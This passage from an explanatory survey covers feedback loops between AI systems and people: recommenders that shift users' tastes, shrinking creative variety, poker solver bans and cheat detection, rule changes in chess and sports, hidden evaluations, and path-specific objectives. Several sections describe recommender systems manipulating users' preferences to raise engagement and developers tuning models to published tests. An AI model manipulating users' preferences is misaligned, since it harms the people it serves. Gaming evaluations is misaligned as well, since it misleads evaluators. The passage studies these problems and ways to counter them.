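Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. The system then rules out any qualifying policy if another is better by at least one of these functions and worse by none, and picks from those that remain. Showing the man conspiracy theories on just one of the three days does not qualify, because it would score −80 by his original wants, while doing nothing would score 30.

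The last two rules avoid the bad outcome in both examples, but only because the system does nothing, which is a problem when its influence would help. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a tired woman is scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge now, but once energised she would want such nudges even when she is tired. The example has the same numbers as the conspiracy one, so every rule in the table gives the same result in both, and any rule that protects the man also prevents the trainer from helping the woman.

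Many people would want a system to help the woman and spare the man, but no rule based only on the numbers and how wants change can do both. Carroll and colleagues accept that it would help to add other relevant facts to the model, such as whether the theories are true or whether the woman signed up for a trainer. But they doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact in advance for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

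Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. They do not prove that no better rule exists, and their examples are deliberately simple. They also assume that the system's designers know all of a person's possible wants and how those wants change. Real designers know much less, so their task is harder. The result is therefore good evidence against expecting a formula to settle the question, but it does not rule out sensible judgements in particular cases. Carroll and colleagues note that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

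In some cases all four standards agree. Suppose a smoker wants to quit, uses an app that openly tries to persuade her, and is glad a year later to have stopped. If she is still glad after learning how the app influenced her, there is little reason to doubt that she is better off. Researchers could ask people similar questions before, during and after they use a recommender or chatbot. Where the answers conflict, it would be better to report each one separately, because an average would hide the disagreement.

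### Better individually, more alike together

Every user of a model may improve while the group loses variety. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, think that researchers who disagree about AI and creativity are often talking about different things, either the novelty of a single work or the diversity of a population of works. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) defines diversity as how spread out the works are, or how many effectively distinct types they include. The second definition is much like Beheim's effective number of Go openings.

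Several experiments are consistent with Doshi and Hauser's results for short stories, which readers liked better but which were more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. Because those studies compared people with a model, they probably overstate the effect on people who only use a model for help. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. When people worked with the same AI assistant, their individual results improved and took less effort, but diversity across the group fell as more of them adopted it.

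*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma, in which people benefit individually from something that harms the group. If so, rewarding writers differently should change the result, and Jo and Raghavan (2026) found that it did in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In two randomised trials, people rewarded for being more original than their peers produced more varied writing than people rewarded for quality alone. Those rewarded for originality still used the AI system but copied less of its text word for word.

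Whether lost variety is a cost depends partly on how a group uses its members' work. Suppose ten people each propose a drug for a disease that nobody can yet treat. Each drug has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Now suppose a model suggests a drug with a 30% chance of working, and all ten people propose it. Each proposal is better than before, but the group's chance of finding a treatment has fallen to 30%. Variety helped because the group needed only one proposal to succeed and nobody knew which one would.

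Suppose ten doctors each treat their own patients for a well-understood infection. Eight prescribe the right antibiotic and two prescribe a useless one. If a model leads all ten to prescribe the right one, the doctors become more alike only because two of them have stopped making a mistake. This still carries some risk, because if bacteria become resistant to that antibiotic, no doctor will be using an alternative that works.

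Variety can also matter because people want different things. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites research on recommenders that learn from responses to their own recommendations. These systems made users more alike and became less useful to them, so the lost variety cannot all have been error. Similarly, when law schools with different missions compete for the same ranking, applicants who want something unusual have less to choose from, even if their preferences were not mistaken.

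In professional Go, four corner patterns came to make up 37% of the total, and we don't know how much of the lost variety was weaker play. Players were right to drop the abandoned patterns if they were worse, but if they were just as good, the game has lost variety for no gain in strength. KataGo's evaluations would not be independent evidence, so a better test would be to have professionals of similar strength play games from both old and new patterns and compare the results. This still would not measure what spectators lose when they see the same corners repeatedly.

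Scientific research is more like the search for a drug. *AI and jobs* also describes an analysis of 67.9 million papers published between 1980 and 2024, and reports the same pattern among scientists who use AI methods, with individuals gaining while the range of topics they collectively study narrows. Some of the neglected topics may have been dead ends. But scientists often cannot tell in advance which questions will matter, so a field that drops many questions at once may take a long time to find out what it missed.

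## Ways to weaken the loop

People can try to weaken a feedback loop by changing the activity, the measure, how developers train the model, or who uses the model. All of these changes have drawbacks, and some remove the model's benefits along with the harm.

### Banning help during a hand

Poker sites let players study with solvers but ban real-time assistance, or help during a hand. *WSOP Names GTO Wizard Official Poker Training Partner for 2026 Series* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the solver company GTO Wizard was the official training partner of the 2026 World Series of Poker, and that the live broadcasts showed whether a player had chosen the action the solver recommended. Pokerati's *RTA in Poker* (2026) describes three forms of real-time assistance: charts of which hands to play, solvers that the player types the current hand into, and programs that read the table and display an answer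 automatically. One operator's policy, *Third Party Tools and Services* (2015), already prohibited advice on the current hand in the year PioSOLVER went on sale.

The ban lets players study a solver at home but not consult it while they play. Jason Koon compared studying a solver to rereading a 100,000-page book. Players forget some of what they study, so they still make mistakes that opponents can notice and profit from.

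In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 16 use of third party software* requires operators that prohibit a type of software to take measures to deter, prevent and detect its use. The iPoker network monitors which programs are running on players' computers, according to RedStar Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games*. This monitoring will not find a solver on a second computer, so operators also look at how people play. The Ritz Herald's *Are AI Solvers Breaking the Online Poker Market?* reports that operators compare a player's decisions over thousands of hands with solver output and flag accounts that match too closely.

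Suppose that strong, honest players choose the solver's preferred action 70% of the time, and a cheat who always uses a solver chooses it 85% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, luck would rarely move an honest player's rate by more than about 4 points, so the cheat would stand out. But someone who used a solver for only one decision in ten would match it about 71.5% of the time, and a site might need 10,000 decisions to distinguish this from luck. Detection becomes harder still when honest players study with solvers. If they improve until they match the solver 75% of the time, a site that still expects 70% will start to suspect honest players who have studied well.

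According to Pokerati, sites can also check whether a player looked up a hand while playing it. There are 22,100 possible flops, so a player who looks up the one on the table is unlikely to have picked it by chance. This check fails if the solver runs on the player's own computer and leaves no record online.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how common this cheating is, or evidence on whether the bans have reduced it. The number of banned accounts is a poor guide, because it rises if either cheating or detection increases. Pokerati considers the current measures inadequate, partly because cheats open new accounts.

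Stricter bans also affect honest players. GGPoker, one of the largest sites, announced that it would ban all outside poker software from 1 December 2026, including programs that display statistics about opponents. It is also blocking screen capture and flagging unusually high win rates (Miller, 2026, *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives*). The ban followed a scandal over "superusers", cheats who can see other players' private cards, so solvers were not the main reason for it. Americas Cardroom (2026) announced that it would block screen capture by default. Players can switch the protection off to stream their games or work with a coach, but someone who wanted a program to read the table could switch it off too.

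Outside investigators rely on some of the banned tools to collect hands. Shortgo's *Poker bots dominate* describes a group that analysed 3.78 million tournament hand histories from a new site and concluded that bots had played more than 70% of the hands. The site said it had banned 724 accounts, while the group estimated there were about 12,000 bots. This is a second-hand report and the group may be wrong, but outsiders can't check such claims if only operators have the records.

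### Shuffling the pieces

Chess organisers can make memorised openings much less useful by changing the starting position. In Chess960, also called Fischer random or freestyle chess, they shuffle the pieces on each player's back row. The bishops must stand on opposite colours, the king must stand between the rooks, and Black's arrangement must mirror White's, which leaves 960 starting positions. The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed these rules in 1996, but memorisation bothered people long before chess engines existed. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, notes that a Dutch enthusiast suggested random starting positions in 1792.

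Chess960 makes it harder to copy an engine's opening moves because a game can start from any of 960 positions. A player who spends 100 hours preparing for the usual starting position would need 96,000 hours to prepare equally well for all of them. She can still use an engine to review her games and learn general principles.

It may also make individual games less fair. Barthelemy evaluated all the starting positions with the engine Stockfish, which measures an advantage in pawns. White had the advantage in 959 of them, by an average of 0.33 pawns, compared with 0.28 in the usual position. The largest advantage was 0.81, but this fell to about 0.5 when the engine searched further ahead.

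Some positions may also be harder to play than others. Barthelemy measured the difficulty of each move by the gap, in pawns, between Stockfish's ratings of the best and second-best options:

difficulty = log₂(1 + e^(−gap/0.1))

A choice between two equally good moves has a difficulty of 1 bit, and a choice where the best move is half a pawn better than the next has a difficulty of almost 0. Over the first ten moves by each side, the total difficulty ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits, with the usual starting position near the average. In some positions, one side's moves were more than 4 bits harder than the other's. This is an odd measure of difficulty, because a player with two equally good moves loses nothing by picking either. But Barthelemy found that people think for longer in positions with higher totals.

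Organisers can cancel out both kinds of unfairness by having opponents play each position twice, once with each colour, though this doubles the number of games. Barthelemy concludes that Chess960 removes the advantage of preparation. This is plausible, but he evaluated positions with an engine and did not test whether people play more varied or creative games from them.

### Changing the rules of a sport

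Baseball teams used records of where each batter usually hit the ball to position their fielders, a tactic called the shift. By 2022 they used it in about a third of batters' turns. The league's batting average, the share of official attempts that end in a hit, had fallen to .243, its lowest since 1968.

In 2023 Major League Baseball required two of the four infielders to stand on each side of second base. It also introduced a clock to limit the time between pitches, enlarged the bases, and restricted how often a pitcher could try to catch a runner off base. The last two changes made it easier for runners to steal a base, which means advancing without waiting for a hit.

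| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batting average | .243 | .248 | .243 |
| Turns ending in a strikeout | 22.4% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| Stolen bases per game, both teams | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Length of a nine-inning game | 3h 04m | 2h 40m | 2h 36m |

Games became much shorter and stolen bases much more common, and both changes lasted. The clock directly limits the time players can take, so it is very likely the main cause of the shorter games. Batting averages rose slightly in 2023 but returned to their old level the next year. The restriction on fielders may still have helped, since left-handed batters, who had faced the most shifts, gained more in 2023 than right-handed ones. Pitchers may have improved enough by 2024 to cancel the gain. The restriction did not reduce strikeouts, because fielders' positions don't matter if the batter misses the ball. It also took away a legitimate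 skill, working out where fielders should stand.

The National Basketball Association unintentionally ran a clearer experiment when it shortened the three-point line to a uniform 22 feet from 1994 to 1997. Most of the line had been almost two feet further from the basket. Attempts per team rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a game in the first season and reached 16.8 in the third. When the league restored the old line, attempts fell to 12.7, which makes it much harder to explain the rise as part of a general trend. A league could probably reduce three-point attempts by moving the line back, but it would have to decide how many it wanted, and coaches would immediately look for the best shots under the new rule.

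### Measures that are harder to aim at

An institution that cannot change the activity may be able to change what it measures, for example by using several measures instead of one. A trick that raises one of a law school's figures by 10 points will raise its overall score by 10 points if that figure is the only measure, but by 2.5 if it is one of four with equal weights. The trick may then not be worth the effort. Managers also seem less likely to mistake a measure for the goal when their bonus depends on several measures.

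Tracking more measures helps only if they don't all miss the same thing. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, for example, none of the four engagement measures captured the anger that hostile posts caused.

Random audits check a few cases thoroughly. If cheating gains a school $10,000 and an audit has a 5% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $200,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. In an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the villages had used. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, but officials also gave more jobs to their relatives. An audit can expose a law school that invents test scores, but it won't stop one from legally hiring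 its own graduates to improve its employment figures.

An evaluator can also hide which measure it will use next. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this option for tests of AI models. It assumes that the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and that the model's developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else.

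Suppose that four skills matter equally, the evaluator can test only two of them, and a developer has 100 units of effort to divide. The model's score on each skill is 10 times the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluator publishes its two tests, the developer will spend 50 units on each, and the model will score 71 on both and zero on the other two skills, an average of 35. If the evaluator instead announces that it will pick one test at random, and the developer thinks all four skills are equally likely to come up, the developer will spend 25 units on each and the model will score 50 on all of them. The test score falls from 71 to 50, but the model is more useful because its average across the four skills rises from 35 to 50.

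The method works rather like a bluff in poker, since the developer is preparing partly for tests that the evaluator does not have. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can fall short of the best one for society:

shortfall ≤ 4 × *B* × distance

*B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. The distance, between 0 and 1, measures how much the developer's beliefs about which tasks will come up differ from how much each task matters. If they match, there is no shortfall. Otherwise the limit can be far above the actual shortfall. If the developer in the example learns that only two skills will ever come up, the distance is ½ and the limit is 4 × 100 × ½ = 200 points, while the actual shortfall is 15 points.

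Developers will learn this sort of thing because each round of testing reveals some of the tasks. In Truong and colleagues' analysis, the limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to

*m*/(*m* + *N*)

where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *N* is the number that exist. With 400 tasks in all, an evaluator that reveals eight per round will reach half the maximum after 50 rounds. Revealing one per round would delay this to round 400, but a score from a single task is almost three times as noisy as one from eight.

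The evaluator can compensate by adding tasks it had missed, for example after users report failures. Truong and colleagues simulated this using 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 benchmark questions. Their evaluator began with tasks that covered only four of eight skills. Without updates, the developer specialised more and more, and did so faster if the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With updates, the problem grew at first and then shrank. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which the researchers say many benchmarks do by default.

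No real developer took part, and real evaluators may not be able to update their benchmarks quickly enough. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to audit.

Hiding a measure also removes useful guidance. A bank that keeps its credit formula secret prevents applicants from shuffling debts between cards to raise their scores. But it also fails to tell them that their scores would rise if they paid off a debt, which might make them more likely to repay a new loan. Secrecy can favour insiders too, since an applicant with a cousin at the bank may find out what counts. School examiners compromise by publishing the syllabus and past papers but keeping the next questions secret. Pupils know what to learn, and they can't safely skip any of it as long as the questions are unpredictable. If examiners rotated topics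 in a fixed order, pupils would drill each year's topic.

### Training that gives no credit for influence

Developers can reduce the incentive to change users by rewarding a system only for its immediate results. But Carroll and colleagues' short-horizon recommender still changed users' tastes, and Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among programs could bring the incentive back.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every round. If a program made people easier to please, another program would then get the benefit. This reduced the problem in their simulations. A platform could similarly assign users to a different version of its recommender each day, but then it couldn't measure how any one version affected people over six months.

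Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, allow a system to plan ahead but give it no credit for results it achieves by changing the user. Suppose a recommender shows a woman one video a day for two days. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 40% chance for a political one. If she sees a political video on the first day, her chance of clicking on another rises to 80%. An ordinary two-day objective favours showing politics twice, which brings an average of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 clicks, over showing gardening twice, which brings 1.0.

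To use a path-specific objective, the developers first map how a recommendation can lead to clicks. Today's video can attract a click today, or it can change the woman's interests and so affect tomorrow's click. They give the second path no credit. They choose a baseline, such as a first day with no recommendations, and estimate what her interests would have been on the second day. In this case, her interests would not have changed. They score the second day's video by these estimated interests, whatever the system showed her on the first day. Politics on both days now scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the system chooses gardening.

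This calculation requires knowing how the woman would have behaved without the system's influence. We assumed this in the example, but a real company cannot observe it once she has seen the recommendations. Suppose most people in its records had already watched a lot of political videos. Its model might then estimate that, even without influence, her chance of clicking on a political video would have risen to 65% by the second day. The system would show her gardening first and politics on the second day, and from then on her interests really would change.

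The company could keep some similar users away from the recommender and find that they click on political videos 40% of the time on average. Each of them might have a 40% chance of clicking, or half might have an 80% chance and the rest none. The average is the same in both cases, so the company cannot use it to work out what this particular woman would have wanted.

Even with a perfect estimate, the objective removes only the reward for changing her interests. If political videos had a 55% chance of a click on the first day, the system would still show her one for that click, and her interests would change anyway. The developers must also decide which influences to exclude. If she learned to garden from the videos and then wanted more advanced ones, a system that excluded every change in her interests would keep recommending beginner videos.

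A penalty on preference shift lowers a system's score for changing users' tastes, whether or not the system benefits from the change. One version scores recommendations by users' current tastes, then adds weighted scores based on their original tastes and on the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. In Carroll and colleagues' results, the long-horizon system scores 1.78 points higher than the short-horizon one by current tastes but a total of 5.17 points lower by the other two standards, so the penalised score favours the short-horizon system only if each of those two standards has a weight of at least 0.34. A company that cares mainly about engagement may choose a low weight.

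The penalty also relies on estimates of users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues' model underestimated the damage done by the long-horizon system. A system trained to avoid an estimated penalty may learn to make changes that the estimate misses, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

### Planning for people's response

Developers can also try to anticipate how people will respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank whose interest rates affect defaults could predict each customer's risk at a given rate. The model might estimate a 5% chance of default at one rate and 8% at a higher one, so its predictions would remain useful when the bank changed its rates. This does not help if customers alter their finances to influence the model, because the bank would then also need to know how they respond to the model itself.

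Nor is anticipating people's response always good for them. The festival organiser who forecast 20,000 visitors did it to attract a larger crowd.

Trivedi and colleagues propose testing AI systems among people and programs that adapt to them. They imagine restaurant-booking systems that make extra reservations to be sure of getting their users a table. This would work well against restaurants that never change their behaviour. If the test let restaurants respond by overbooking, developers might discover before release that diners would end up without tables. The test would be informative only if the simulated restaurants responded much as real ones do.

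### Keeping some people off the model

A platform can keep a random group of users off its recommender and compare them with everyone else. The comparison shows whether the recommender is changing people, though it does not weaken the loop by itself. Suppose the platform wants to detect a one-point difference in how warmly people feel towards the other political party, on a 100-point scale where answers typically vary by 25 points. It would need about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding it, which is a small number for a service with 100 million users.

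The platform should ideally choose who goes without the recommender when people join. The lasting effect of X's algorithm on whom people followed suggests that someone who leaves a recommender after five years is still influenced by it. People who never use it can still be affected by friends and publishers who do. They may also miss out on something useful, which matters more if the model recommends medical treatment than videos.

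Randomising a small share of what people see can weaken the loop directly. If a platform showed two equally appealing videos in random order to 1% of visitors and used those clicks to compare them, it would not mistake the effect of appearing at the top of the page for popularity. However, those visitors would sometimes get a worse page.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer people at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The alternative could be a chronological feed, or it could show everyone the platform's most popular posts. The second option would stop the system from learning what keeps a particular person watching, but it could still make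 popular posts more popular.

Platforms can also offer a feed without profiling as an option, without making it the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram did not preserve users' choice of such a feed, and ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice.

There is little evidence that feeds that don't profile users change people's opinions. In the Meta experiment, chronological feeds had no detectable effect on political attitudes, although they showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also showed fewer uncivil posts. As long as most people keep the profiled feed, publishers will keep writing posts that do well in it, and those posts will also appear in the feeds without profiling.
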